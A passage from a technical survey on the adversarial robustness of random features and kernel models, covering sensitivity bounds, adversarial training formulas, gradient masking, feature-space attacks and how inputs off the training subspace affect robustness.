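Under these assumptions, the interpolating model's sensitivity at a fresh test input is, with high probability, at least of order n^(1/6), regardless of width. This bound holds for any target function, even one that suits the weights.

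The first of the proof's three steps isolates the noise. The fitted predictor depends linearly on the labels, so its gradient at a test input x is Ay, where y is the vector of labels and A is a d×n matrix that does not depend on them. The noise is independent of everything else, so on average it adds τ²‖A‖² to the gradient's squared length, where ‖A‖ is the Frobenius norm. The target's part of the labels cannot reliably cancel this, and the sensitivity is at least (τ/2)·√d·‖A‖ with high probability.

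The second step splits A into two factors. One is the inverse of the n×n kernel matrix of the training data. The other, which Bombari and colleagues call the interaction matrix, links the gradients of the features at the test input to their values at the training inputs. Its i-th column is

Σ_j w_j σ′(w_j·x) σ̃(w_j·x_i),

where σ̃ is the activation minus its mean over the inputs. This column is the direction in which a correction at x_i tilts the predictor at x, before the inverse kernel matrix rescales it. Subtracting the means is the hardest part of the argument, because the average feature produces one huge eigenvalue in the kernel matrix that would otherwise make the bound useless. The subtraction leaves an error of order √(n + d)/d in ‖A‖, which is negligible only if n is much smaller than d^1.5.

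In the third step, they compute the size of the interaction matrix, which is close to (E[σ′])² · m√(n/d). The largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, after the subtraction, is of order m(n + d)/d. Dividing one by the other cancels m, which is why more features do not help. The sensitivity is then at least of order

τ · d√n/(n + d).

For n below d, this is of order √n, which agrees with Dohmatob. For n above d, it is of order d/√n, which exceeds n^(1/6) as long as n is below d^1.5. The paper also gives d/√n for n below d, but that cannot be right because another bound in the same proof limits the sensitivity to order √n. The theorem's n^(1/6) still holds in both ranges.

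The assumption n ≪ d^1.5 forces d to grow with n, so the sixth root does not mean that more data make the model steeper at a fixed input dimension. For d = 1,000, d/√n falls from 32 at n = 1,000 to about 6 at n = 30,000.

### Why the square activation escapes

Bombari and colleagues simulated the model with Gaussian inputs, d = 1,000, n = 400, 800 and 1,600, and up to about 40,000 features. In their plots, the average sensitivity is roughly 25 to 45 for tanh and 5 to 30 for the square, σ(t) = t². With tanh it levels off as m grows, while with the square it keeps falling. On two-class problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10, it reaches about 150 and 800, again with tanh above the square. Simulations in their appendix show the same contrast between a smoothed ReLU (about 25 to 40 on Gaussian inputs) and the cosine (about 10 to 30).

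The square and the cosine are even functions, so their derivatives average to zero and the leading term of the interaction matrix vanishes. In the kernel limit, the tanh kernel is roughly linear in x·x_i, so fitting the noise at x_i adds the same slope at every x. With the square, fitting the noise adds a slope proportional to x·x_i/d, which is only about 1/√d for a typical test input, so the correction mainly affects inputs that point towards x_i or away from it.

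We can estimate the effect of noise alone. Suppose the labels are pure noise with variance 1 and m is much larger than n. For tanh, replacing each feature by its linear part plus independent noise, as Mel and Pennington did, gives

sensitivity² ≈ (d/2) · [(1 + q + κ)/√((1 − q + κ)² + 4qκ) − 1], with q = n/d.

Here κ is the variance of the activation's nonlinear part plus λ/m, divided by the variance of its linear part. Without a ridge penalty it is 0.075 for tanh. For the square, a similar calculation gives

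sensitivity² ≈ 2nd/m + 4n/d.

The table shows both estimates for d = 1,000.

| Training samples n | tanh, no penalty | tanh, penalty λ = 0.34m | Square, m = 10,000 | Square, m = 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| 800 | 34 | 12 | 13 | 7 |
| 1,600 | 32 | 14 | 18 | 9 |

The estimates fall in or near the ranges in the plots. The tanh column peaks near n = d because tanh is almost linear, and n = d is where linear regression can only just interpolate. For the square, the first term is twice nd/m, and nd/m is the square of the rate in the law of robustness, so this activation comes close to the best possible under the law until m approaches d². Bombari and colleagues proved a matching rate for a linearised network with an even activation. The ridge penalty in the third column more than halves the sensitivity for tanh, even though the model still fits more than half of the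 noise, with a training error between 0.28 and 0.47.

Here, the model with low sensitivity also learns little of the target. A model built from even features gives the same output for x and −x, so it cannot learn a linear target at all. With isotropic inputs and far fewer than d² samples, it can't learn much of a general quadratic target either. Its output hardly varies from one test input to the next, so its slopes are small. The relative gradient energy corrects for this small variation and reverses the ranking of the activations. It is 2 for the square, whose predictor is purely quadratic, and close to 1 for tanh, whose predictor is almost linear.

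When inputs have no preferred directions, even a perfect predictor of a linear target with variance 1 is "not robust" in the theorem's sense. Its sensitivity is 32 at d = 1,000. Comparing the target with noise of the same variance is more informative, because fitting the noise can add about as much slope as fitting the target but doesn't improve the predictions.

### Clean labels

The lower bound is proportional to τ, so it is zero for noiseless labels, but a model fitted to such labels may still be fragile. Mei and Montanari found that when n and m are proportional to d, the target's nonlinear part acts as extra noise. The estimates for tanh should then also apply to noiseless labels, with the variance of the nonlinear part replacing the noise variance.

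*Classification and Adversarial examples in an Overparameterized Linear Model* (Narang, Muthukumar and Sahai, 2021) shows that a model can be fragile even when there is no noise, the inputs are one-dimensional and the model can represent the target. The features are sine and cosine waves, and the model interpolates labels of +1 and −1 with the smallest possible norm.

The simplest case has n evenly spaced training inputs, all with the label +1. The right answer is a constant function. But a cosine that completes a whole number of periods between neighbouring training inputs also equals 1 at each of them, so the data cannot distinguish it from the constant. Signal processing calls such a wave an alias. The minimum-norm solution spreads its weight over the constant and all its aliases. With L aliases of equal weight and a somewhat larger weight on the constant, the predictor is

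f = a + (1 − a) · (1 + 2 Σ_ℓ cos(2πℓu))/(2L + 1), with ℓ running from 1 to L.

Here u is the distance to the nearest training input, in units of the spacing, and a increases with the extra weight on the constant. The waves reinforce each other at the training inputs, overshoot just beside them and nearly cancel elsewhere. For a = 0.1 and L = 50, the predictor is 1 at the training inputs and close to 0.1 almost everywhere else, but it dips to about −0.1 on either side of each training input. The predictor gets the sign wrong on only about 1.3% of inputs, but an attacker who can move an input by half the spacing can always reach one of them.

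Narang and colleagues call this pattern spatial localisation. They proved that, for suitable feature weights, the classification error goes to 0 as n grows while the error under perturbations of order 1/n goes to 1. The result also holds when each random feature is a random sum of waves, provided the number of features grows faster than the number of frequencies. With fewer random features (but still more than n), they again found many adversarial examples in simulations, but these were spread over the whole input range instead of clustering near the training points.

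This fit is worse than its classification error suggests. In the example, the predictor is near 0.1 where it should be 1, and its mean squared error is about 0.8. A ridge penalty does not help, because for these labels it multiplies the whole predictor by one factor and leaves every sign unchanged. Giving the constant feature more weight does help, because the predictor is positive everywhere once a exceeds about 0.18. Better alignment between the features and the target therefore fixes the problem here, whereas in Bombari and colleagues' theorem the noise makes the model steep whatever the target is.

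### Attackers who can reach a training point

An interpolating model can be fragile even if it isn't steep at typical inputs. It outputs the noisy label at each training input, so an attacker can move a test input onto a nearby training input whose label has a large error. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, calculated how much robustness the best possible interpolating method loses, whatever the model. They assume a smooth target, Gaussian noise, a fixed input dimension d and inputs spread over the unit cube.

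Interpolation need not harm ordinary test error in this setting, since some interpolating methods achieve the best possible rate. Under attacks of size r, interpolation adds a term to the risk equal to the expected largest squared noise among the training points within distance r of the test input. The number of such points is of order nr^d. If nr^d is far below 1, the extra risk is also of order nr^d, roughly the chance that any training point is that close. If it is of order 1, the risk no longer shrinks as n grows. If it is much larger, the risk grows like log(nr^d), because the largest noise value increases with the number of points.

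More data can therefore make an interpolating model worse under attack, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. In one of their one-dimensional simulations with r = 0.1, raising the sample size n from 80 to 300 increased the adversarial risk of an interpolating method from 1.23 to 2.25, while the risk of a smooth, non-interpolating method fell from 0.19 to 0.12.

Another simulation shows that gradients can fail to reveal this kind of fragility. Peng and Yang took a smooth fit and changed it only at the training inputs, moving its value at each one to within 0.3 of the label. The test error stayed at 0.072, but the adversarial risk at r = 0.05 rose from 0.16 to 0.49. The gradient energy did not change, because the changed points have probability zero.

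In high dimensions, small attacks rarely reach a training point. Suppose 300 training inputs are uniform on the unit cube and an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.1. From a typical input, the attacker can reach about 12 training points on average in two dimensions, but only about 0.004 in seven. This mechanism therefore matters mostly for inputs with few effective dimensions. The slopes in Bombari and colleagues' theorem arise in high dimensions, far from any training point.

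Peng and Yang proved that if the model may miss each label by order √(log n), the best possible adversarial risk has the same rate as without any interpolation requirement. The largest of n Gaussian noise values is also of order √(log n), so with this tolerance the model does not have to fit even the worst label errors. A smaller tolerance, such as a constant one, does not achieve the same rate unless r is very small.

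Early stopping had a similar effect when they trained a neural network to predict a car's fuel economy from its weight and horsepower. Between 30 and 1,000 passes over the data, the median test error rose by 14%, from 0.60 to 0.68, while the error under attacks of size 0.1 more than doubled, from 1.3 to 3.0. The test error was lowest after 30 passes, and the error under attack was lowest after 20.

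## Do more random features help or hurt under attack?

Two papers reach different conclusions. In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) derived an exact formula for the adversarial risk of adversarially trained random features models and concluded that using many more features than training samples generally hurts. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) attacked random features classifiers trained on images and found that models with Gaussian weights became steadily more robust as they gained features. These results conflict less than they seem to, mainly because the two papers train their models differently and vary the number of features over different ranges.

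### An exact formula for adversarial training

Hassani and Javanmard's target is linear, with labels y = β·x + noise, where ‖β‖ = 1 and the noise has variance τ². The inputs are standard Gaussian and the weight vectors w_j are uniform on the unit sphere, so neither has a preferred direction. The activation is a ReLU with its mean subtracted. Adversarial training picks the output weights z that minimise the average of

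max over ‖δ_i‖ ≤ r of (y_i − f(x_i + δ_i))²

over the n training samples. This problem has no explicit solution like that of ridge regression, but its limit can be calculated when n, d and m grow in proportion.

The calculation starts with the attacker. A shift of length r changes a typical w_j·x by only about r/√d, because the weight vectors are nearly orthogonal to each other and the shift cannot point along all of them. Few ReLUs therefore cross their kink. Within the attacker's reach f is almost linear, and the worst absolute error at a sample is

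|y_i − f(x_i)| + r‖∇f(x_i)‖.

In this limit, the first-order expansion behind gradient energy becomes exact. The gradient also has nearly the same length at almost every input, so Hassani and Javanmard replace ‖∇f(x_i)‖ with √G, where the gradient energy G depends on the output weights but not on the individual sample.

Next, Hassani and Javanmard replace each feature σ(w_j·x) with ½w_j·x + 0.30u_j, where the u_j are independent standard Gaussian variables that stand in for the nonlinear part. They prove that this leaves the limiting adversarial risk unchanged. Mel and Pennington used the same replacement for ordinary training.

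The remaining problem is a minimisation over z and a maximisation over an auxiliary vector u, coupled through a large Gaussian matrix X in the term uᵀXz. By the convex Gaussian min-max theorem, this term can be replaced with ‖z‖(g·u) + ‖u‖(h·z), where g and h are random vectors, without changing the limit of the optimum. The long vectors then matter only through a few averages, so the problem reduces to an optimisation over five numbers, which a computer solves quickly.

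If M² is the test error with label noise included, the resulting risk has the form

adversarial risk = M² + r²G + 1.60·r·M·√G.

It has the same three parts as the risk of the misaligned quadratic model: the error, the slope, and their product.

### Where extra features hurt

Hassani and Javanmard compared the formula with models trained by gradient descent for d = 100, n = 300 and τ² = 0.5, and the two agreed closely. As r approaches zero, the risk curve shows double descent, with its peak at m = n and its lowest point at infinite width. As r grows, the peak moves to larger m. For r of 1 or more, the risk rises from 1.5 at very small m to a peak beyond m = n, then falls but stays above 1.5. A model that always predicts zero has a risk of exactly 1 + τ² = 1.5, so for these r, adversarial training does worse than that model at every width.

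This happens even though adversarial training could have returned z = 0. The fitted model does better than z = 0 on the training samples, but partly by fitting their noise, and the advantage disappears on fresh inputs.

There was also little to gain, because at this noise level even unlimited data would not help against strong attacks. Applying the risk formula to a shrunken copy of the target, s·β, gives a best choice of s ≈ 0.032 at r = 1, with a risk of 1.499, and s = 0 from about r = 1.02. An attack of length 1 along β changes the true answer by a full standard deviation, but adversarial risk is still measured against the old answer. With noiseless labels, though, s = 0.5 would have a risk of 0.90 at r = 1, while the trained model's risk stays above 1, so overfitting alone explains the model's high risk in that case.

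Under weak attacks, extra features start to hurt only at a larger m. With noiseless labels and r up to 0.5, or τ² = 0.5 and r up to 0.05, the best number of features is finite but larger than n. More data lowers the best m/n. For r = 0.1 and 100 or 1,000 samples per input dimension, some of the error curves rise over the whole plotted range of m/n. A linear target needs only a few features per dimension, and at n = 100d a model with m = 0.1n already has ten. Further features mostly let the model fit noise, with or without an attack. For ordinary least squares with τ² = 0.5, the test error on clean inputs rises from 0.60 at m = 0.1n to 1.01 at m = 0.5n.

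The law of robustness, which seems to imply the opposite, applies only to models that fit some of the label noise. Hassani and Javanmard point out that a robust model may not need to interpolate.

### The same problem with ordinary training

Hassani and Javanmard studied only adversarial training, but their risk formula also holds for other ways of choosing z, as long as the output weights are not too large or uneven. We can therefore keep their data and features, fit the model by ordinary least squares (with the smallest-norm solution when m > n), and calculate M² and G from the standard random-matrix formulas. For n = 3d and τ² = 0.5, this gives the following risks.

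| Features per sample, m/n | Gradient energy | No attack | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.44 | 1.58 | 2.27 | 3.37 |
| 0.5 | 2.56 | 1.62 | 1.97 | 3.89 | 7.43 |
| 2 | 2.35 | 1.33 | 1.64 | 3.33 | 6.51 |
| 5 | 1.26 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.99 | 3.77 |
| Kernel limit | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 1.54 | 2.84 |
| Always predict zero | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Beyond m = n, more features lower the risk at every attack size in the table. Both the error and the slope fall because the output weights shrink after the peak. Whether the widest model also beats a tiny model or predicting zero depends on the attack size. At r = 0.1 it is clearly the best, at r = 0.5 it is about as good as predicting zero, and at r = 1 it is far worse. So even with isotropic inputs and a linear target, whether more features help depends on which two widths one compares. The gradient energy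 levels off at a positive value, which is consistent with Bombari and colleagues' lower bound of order n^(1/6) on sensitivity at any width.

### Random features on images

Yadav and colleagues ran most of their experiments on three sets of 28×28-pixel images: Fashion-MNIST (clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits). They measured robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after an attack. Most attacks could change every pixel by up to a set limit, which varied from 0.1/255 to 55/255 of the brightness range. Others limited the Euclidean length of the change. The main attacks followed the gradient of the loss for many small steps. They used two such methods and reported the lower of the two resulting accuracies.

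Yadav and colleagues trained the random features classifiers in the ordinary way, with a ridge penalty and either squared error or cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification) as the loss. They chose the settings that gave the best accuracy on clean validation images. They varied m from 10,000 to 60,000 features for the ten-class tasks, and compared 5,000 and 20,000 features for tasks with only two of the classes.

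With Gaussian weights, whose features approximate the Gaussian kernel, both clean and robust accuracy rose with the number of features on all three datasets and for both losses. But even wide models were far from their kernel limit. On Fashion-MNIST, a classifier with 50,000 features and cross-entropy loss had 89.7% accuracy on clean images and 42.9% under attacks of size 8/255. An exact Gaussian kernel classifier with the same loss had 87.0% and 72.3%. The kernel widths were tuned separately, which may explain part of this gap.

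Another reason robustness needs more features than accuracy does is that the features oscillate quickly. Suppose a finite model differs from its kernel limit by a ripple of typical size 0.01, which would rarely change a predicted class. If the ripple oscillates as fast as the features, whose weight vectors have length about √784 = 28, its typical slope is 0.28. A step of length 0.5 in the right direction can change the output by about 0.12, twelve times the ripple's typical size. An attack of 8/255 on every pixel can be longer than that step, with a length of up to 0.88.

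### Gradients that mislead the attacker

Laplacian features approximate the kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖/s), where s is the length scale. Their weights come from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the mean squared length of a weight vector is infinite. When these features were trained with squared error, clean accuracy improved as m grew, but robust accuracy went up and down. With cross-entropy training, robust accuracy rose as m grew.

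Some of these models looked extremely robust under gradient-based attacks. Yadav and colleagues checked this with an attack that never uses the model's gradient. It adds a small random pattern to the image, subtracts the same pattern from the original image, and compares the two losses. It averages 16 such comparisons to estimate which direction increases the loss. This attack should be weaker because it has less information. The table gives robust accuracies in per cent for models with 50,000 features and cross-entropy loss.

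| Change per pixel | Gaussian features, Fashion-MNIST: gradient attack | Gradient-free attack | Laplacian features, KMNIST: gradient attack | Gradient-free attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| 1/255 | 84.6 | 85.7 | 87.2 | 77.1 |
| 4/255 | 63.7 | 69.6 | 85.8 | 56.3 |
| 8/255 | 42.9 | 49.2 | 84.6 | 30.1 |
| 20/255 | 6.9 | 16.0 | 81.1 | 8.6 |

For Gaussian features, the gradient attack is stronger than the gradient-free attack, as expected. For Laplacian features, it misses most of the adversarial examples. At 20/255, it leaves an apparent accuracy of 81%, while the gradient-free attack reduces accuracy to below the 10% expected from guessing. This is gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist close to the input but the gradient does not point towards them. Robustness tests that rely on gradients then overstate robustness, sometimes greatly.

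Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to the heavy-tailed weights, and a rough calculation shows how this could work. Suppose each output weight is of order 1/m. The longest of m weight vectors drawn from a Cauchy distribution has a length that grows in proportion to m, so its feature contributes about the same amount to the gradient however large m is. Its contribution to the output, however, is at most of order 1/m. The gradient therefore points largely along a few very long weight vectors, and in those directions the output oscillates quickly but only slightly. An attacker who steps along the gradient crosses many of these small oscillations and gains nothing. The gradient-free attack compares points a finite distance apart, which limits the influence of the fastest oscillations. For such a model, gradient energy would be as misleading as a gradient attack, because oscillations that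 barely affect the output would make it huge.

The exact Laplacian kernel showed no masking and was much more robust. With logistic loss on KMNIST, it kept 85.1% accuracy at 8/255 under the gradient attack and 88.0% under the gradient-free attack. The model with 50,000 random features had kept 30% under the gradient-free attack. Random features can evidently approximate a kernel's values well without matching its robustness.

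### Kernels, networks and length scale

On the three image datasets, exact kernel machines usually lost accuracy more slowly under attack than ordinarily trained neural networks, with gaps of up to 40 percentage points on ten-class tasks. Some also beat adversarially trained networks. On KMNIST at 40/255, a Gaussian kernel with logistic loss kept 73.4% accuracy, against 28.0% for a small convolutional network adversarially trained at 16/255.

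The training loss mattered just as much, though, since the same Gaussian kernel trained with squared error kept only 12.5%. The kernels also didn't have an advantage on every dataset. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the convolutional network was about as robust as the kernels under Euclidean attacks and more robust under per-pixel attacks. On a table of census data, a fully connected network was clearly better.

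The kernel's length scale is the distance over which two inputs count as similar. For the Laplacian kernel with squared error, a shorter length scale often lowered clean accuracy but raised accuracy under strong attacks. For the Gaussian kernel, the effect varied between datasets and did not always go in one direction. Rougher kernels were also more robust than smoother ones on three of four datasets.

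This result is surprising because short length scales and rough kernels allow steep slopes. A short length scale may help by confining each training image's influence to its neighbourhood, like the bumps in Bubeck and Sellke's construction. However, Yadav and colleagues ran these comparisons on exact kernels. In a random features model, halving the length scale doubles the length of the weight vectors, which steepens any ripple left by a finite number of features. The benefit may therefore appear only with many more features.

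### What could explain the conflict?

Yadav and colleagues argue that their results cast doubt on whether Hassani and Javanmard's conclusion holds in practice, and suggest that assuming isotropy made the theory too pessimistic. They did not test this explanation, for example by equalising the variances of the image directions and repeating the experiment. Several other differences between the studies could explain the conflict instead.

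The simplest is the range of widths. Fashion-MNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST each have 60,000 training images. Unless Yadav and colleagues trained on a much smaller subset, their ten-class models ranged from a sixth as many features as samples to about as many, so these experiments stop roughly where overparametrisation begins. A pair of classes has about 12,000 training images, so the two-class models with 5,000 and 20,000 features lie on either side of m = n. But two widths cannot reveal a peak or a minimum between them, or a rise at larger widths.

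In Hassani and Javanmard's theory, more features can also hurt robustness below m = n when there are many samples per input dimension, and the image data have about 77. But a linear target is fully learnable with a few features per dimension, whereas image classes depend nonlinearly on the pixels, and degree counting implies that more features keep improving accuracy. Clean accuracy did rise with m in the experiments. Some of the gain in robust accuracy must come from that rise, because an image the model already misclassifies can't count as correct under attack.

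The effect of extra features also depends on training. In the table for ordinary least squares, risk falls as m grows past n, even with Hassani and Javanmard's isotropic inputs, so isotropy alone cannot make extra features harmful. Regularisation matters too. Yadav and colleagues tuned a ridge penalty, which removes or flattens the peak near m = n, while Hassani and Javanmard let theirs go to zero, and their adversarial training adds little regularisation under weak attacks.

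Unlike a regression model, a classifier cannot become more robust by shrinking its output. Vilucchio and colleagues also studied adversarial training with Gaussian inputs and growing dimensions, but for classification, in a model whose features are transformations of a smaller set of hidden variables. They found that more parameters can lower the overall error under attack. But under consistent attacks, which leave the target unchanged, more parameters could make some initially correct predictions easier to flip, and the trends could reverse at extreme widths. So more parameters do not always hurt, even with adversarial training and Gaussian inputs.

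For linear classifiers, adversarial training may not make much difference. In *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022) analysed two Gaussian classes and found a threshold in the number of samples per dimension. Below the threshold, a linear classifier can separate the training data with a margin large enough to withstand the attack. In this range, training against Euclidean attacks had no effect on clean accuracy, while training against per-coordinate attacks lowered it. Above the threshold, training against Euclidean attacks improved clean accuracy.

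Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, showed that extra parameters in linear regression can help or hurt depending on the attack norm. A Euclidean attack of size r changes the output of a linear predictor with coefficient vector b by at most r‖b‖. An attack that shifts every coordinate by up to r changes it by at most r times the sum of the absolute coefficients. In one of their examples with minimum-norm fits, adding features beyond n lowered the test error and the risk under Euclidean attacks but raised the risk under per-coordinate attacks.

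A second example uses m weak measurements of the answer y, each equal to y/√m plus noise of variance 1/m. Their sum divided by √m predicts y with a mean squared error of 1/m. With 10,000 measurements, the error is 0.0001, but shifting each measurement by 0.01 moves the prediction by 1.

But in these examples the features are the inputs, so each new feature gives the attacker one more number to change. In a random features model, the attacker can change only the d inputs, however many features the model computes from them. For a 28×28 image, a per-pixel attack is, to first order, between 1 and 28 times as damaging as a Euclidean attack of the same numerical size, at any m. The choice of norm could reverse the trend only if wider models spread their gradients over many more pixels, so it is an unlikely explanation here.

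Attack size is a more plausible explanation. Hassani and Javanmard find the clearest harm at r = 1 and above, where the attack changes the true answer by at least one standard deviation. By contrast, an image of a shirt is still recognizable as a shirt after a change of 8/255 per pixel. Structured inputs help limit how much an attack changes the true answer, because they allow a target with gentler slopes. This is the best argument for the isotropy hypothesis, but it concerns how high the risk is at a given width more than whether the risk rises or falls with m.

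On this evidence, the different ranges of m/n, the nonlinear target and the regularised ordinary training are enough to explain why Yadav and colleagues saw improvement. Isotropy may also contribute, but nothing in either paper shows that it must.

### Perturbing the features instead of the inputs

Adversarial training of kernel models is hard because the worst input perturbation has no exact formula outside special limits. Yadav and colleagues approximate adversarial training by penalising the length of the gradient at each training input. On a ten-class task, this took about 24 hours, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary training with the same loss. It made the classifier more robust, though they used an exact Gaussian kernel rather than random features.

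Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, avoid the problem by moving the attack. A kernel implicitly maps each input x to a vector φ(x), possibly with infinitely many coordinates, such that k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′) and every function in the kernel's space is linear in φ(x). Their imaginary attacker shifts φ(x_i) by any vector of length at most δ, instead of shifting x_i. Because the predictor is linear in φ(x), the worst squared error is exactly

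(|y_i − f(x_i)| + δ‖f‖)²,

where ‖f‖ is the norm of f in the kernel's space. This is the expression from Hassani and Javanmard's first two steps with ‖f‖ in place of the root of the gradient energy, and it needs no limit. The resulting problem is convex, and Ribeiro and colleagues solve it by repeating kernel ridge regression with updated sample weights. For a random features model the norm would be that of the output weights z, so the method resembles a ridge penalty that adjusts itself to the size of the errors. If δ shrinks like 1/√n, their error bound on clean data matches that of a well-tuned ridge penalty without requiring knowledge of the noise level.

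The two kinds of attack differ in what they can reach. Every small change to x moves φ(x) a little, but most small changes to φ(x) do not correspond to any input. An attacker in feature space is therefore at least as strong as one who is restricted to the matching input changes, and the feature-space loss is an upper bound on the input-space loss. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), a feature radius δ below √2 covers every input change of length up to

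√((1/γ) log(2/(2 − δ²))),

which is about δ/√(2γ) for small δ. (The paper's table has δ where its own definition of distance gives δ², which makes the guaranteed radius too large for δ below 1.) For the rougher kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖), the radius is only about δ²/(2γ), so the same δ protects against much smaller input changes.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on Abalone, a small dataset for predicting the age of shellfish from physical measurements. The table gives R², which is 1 minus the normalised test error, so a model that always predicts the mean scores 0.

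| Training | No attack | Euclidean attack, size 0.1 | Attack of 0.1 on every coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression, tuned on clean data | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature-space attack, δ shrinking like 1/√n | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature-space attack, δ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature-space attack, δ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input-space attack, Euclidean | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
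| Input-space attack, every coordinate | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

Models trained on feature-space attacks withstood input attacks better than models trained on input attacks did. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the feature-space problem is easier to optimise. The input-space models do look almost the same as plain ridge regression in every column, which suggests that their training barely changed the fit. The comparison doesn't include a ridge model with its penalty tuned for robustness. Such a model might have done as well, since a larger penalty also shrinks ‖f‖.

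## What happens when inputs leave the directions or the distribution seen in training?

An attacker can push an input in any direction, including directions in which the training inputs never varied. A random features model responds to such changes because its weight vectors point in all directions, but training does not control this response. For minimum-norm fits, this fragility should fade as the model gets wider. Ordinary changes in the input distribution cause related errors, which extra features reduce but do not remove.

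### Directions the training data never explored

Suppose that all inputs lie in a subspace P with d − ℓ dimensions, which leaves ℓ directions unexplored. Split each weight vector into a part w_j∥ inside P and a part w_j⊥ at right angles to it. For x in P, w_j·x equals w_j∥·x, so neither the features nor the fitted output weights depend on w_j⊥. The gradient does depend on it. Its component outside P is

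Σ_j z_j σ′(w_j·x) w_j⊥.

We could redraw every w_j⊥ after training without changing any prediction on P, and this component would change completely.

To estimate its size, let the coordinates of the weight vectors be independent Gaussians with variance v. For given output weights, the mean squared length of the component is then

ℓ v Σ_j z_j² σ′(w_j·x)².

A minimum-norm fit has ‖z‖² = yᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹y. The entries of ΦΦᵀ grow in proportion to m, so ‖z‖² falls as 1/m and the gradient outside P shrinks as 1/√m.

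Linear features, σ(t) = t, give exact numbers. Let the target be β·x with β in P, and let the noiseless training inputs span P. The fit then has the correct slope β inside P, and the mean squared gradient outside P is

‖β‖² · ℓ/(m − (d − ℓ) − 1).

For 784-pixel images that vary in only 32 directions, a model's typical slope outside P is 0.88 times its slope inside P with 1,000 features, 0.27 times with 10,000, and 0.09 times with 100,000.

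In the kernel limit, the slope outside P is zero if the weight distribution is the same in every direction. The kernel k(x, x′) then depends only on the lengths of x and x′ and on their inner product. A step u outside P leaves every x·x_i unchanged, and the steps u and −u lengthen x equally. So f(x + u) = f(x − u), and the slope along u is zero. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), f(x + u) = exp(−‖u‖²/2) f(x), so if a classifier predicts by the sign of f, an attacker cannot change the prediction by moving any distance outside P. Since images vary mostly in a few directions, this effect may contribute to the gains in robustness that Yadav and colleagues measured as they added Gaussian features.

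Starting gradient descent from random output weights would undo this. Training changes only the combinations of features that affect the model's outputs on the training inputs, and leaves the rest of the initial weights as they were. If those initial weights have variance 1/m, their squares sum to about 1 at any width, so the gradient outside P no longer fades as the width grows.

The fragility also persists at infinite width if the weights in the unexplored directions are correlated with those in the explored ones. Suppose every house in the training data has the same ceiling height, recorded as zero deviation from the standard, and each weight vector puts twice as much weight on ceiling height as on floor area. The model then treats an extra unit of ceiling height like two extra units of floor area, however many features it has. In general, if w_j⊥ equals a fixed matrix A times w_j∥ plus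 independent noise, the gradient outside P tends to A times the gradient inside P, so this mismatch between the inputs and the random weights makes the predictor fragile.

### Trained networks that keep part of their random start

The same thing happens in networks whose first layer learns. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies two-class problems with inputs in P, using networks whose first layer is trained by gradient descent and whose output weights are fixed at ±1/√m. Gradient descent changes a first-layer weight vector only by adding multiples of training inputs, which all lie in P, so w_j⊥ stays at its random initial value.

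With the usual initial variance of 1/d per coordinate, they proved that the gradient outside P at any x in P has length at least

√(kℓ/(2md)),

where k is the number of units active at x. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). If half the units are active and 752 of 784 directions are unexplored, it is 0.49 at every width. Width doesn't help here because the squared output weights always sum to 1, whereas those of a minimum-norm random features model shrink.

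A steep slope doesn't prove that a small step can flip the predicted class, so Melamed and colleagues also constructed such a step. Its direction is the sum of w_j⊥ over the units with negative output weights minus the sum over those with positive ones. Apart from its sign, the direction is the same for every x in P. The required length is at most

8√2 · |f(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where k′ counts the active units whose output weights oppose the current prediction. If constant fractions of the units and directions count towards k′ and ℓ, the length is of the order of the output |f(x)|. Training nearly stops once the outputs are of order log²d, so in high dimension the step is small compared with an input of length √d. But this second theorem requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)log(m²d), which for d = 784 allows at most three hidden units. Melamed and colleagues regard the condition as a limitation of their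 proof technique.

They proved that two remedies reduce the gradient outside P. The first is to lower the initial standard deviation of the first-layer weights from 1/√d to 1/(d√2), which brings the gradient down to at most 1/√d. The second is to penalize the squared first-layer weights, so that each training step of size η multiplies w_j⊥ by 1 − ηλ, while training on the data keeps rebuilding w_j∥. With ηλ = 0.001 and d = 784, about 3,700 steps achieve the same bound. In an experiment on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions, smaller initial weights made a three-layer network harder to attack outside the subspace but had almost no effect on attacks within it.

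Shrinking the frozen weights w_j would not help a random features model with ReLU features and no ridge penalty. Halving every w_j halves the features, but the fit then doubles the output weights, so the predictor stays the same. A ridge penalty does help because it shrinks the output weights, and the gradient outside P is proportional to their size.

Real images lie close to a subspace but not exactly in it. Melamed and colleagues found that 86 of MNIST's 784 principal directions account for 90% of the variance, and 153 account for 95%. The small variance in the remaining directions gives training some control over them, and it may also carry information about the label.

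### When small differences are informative

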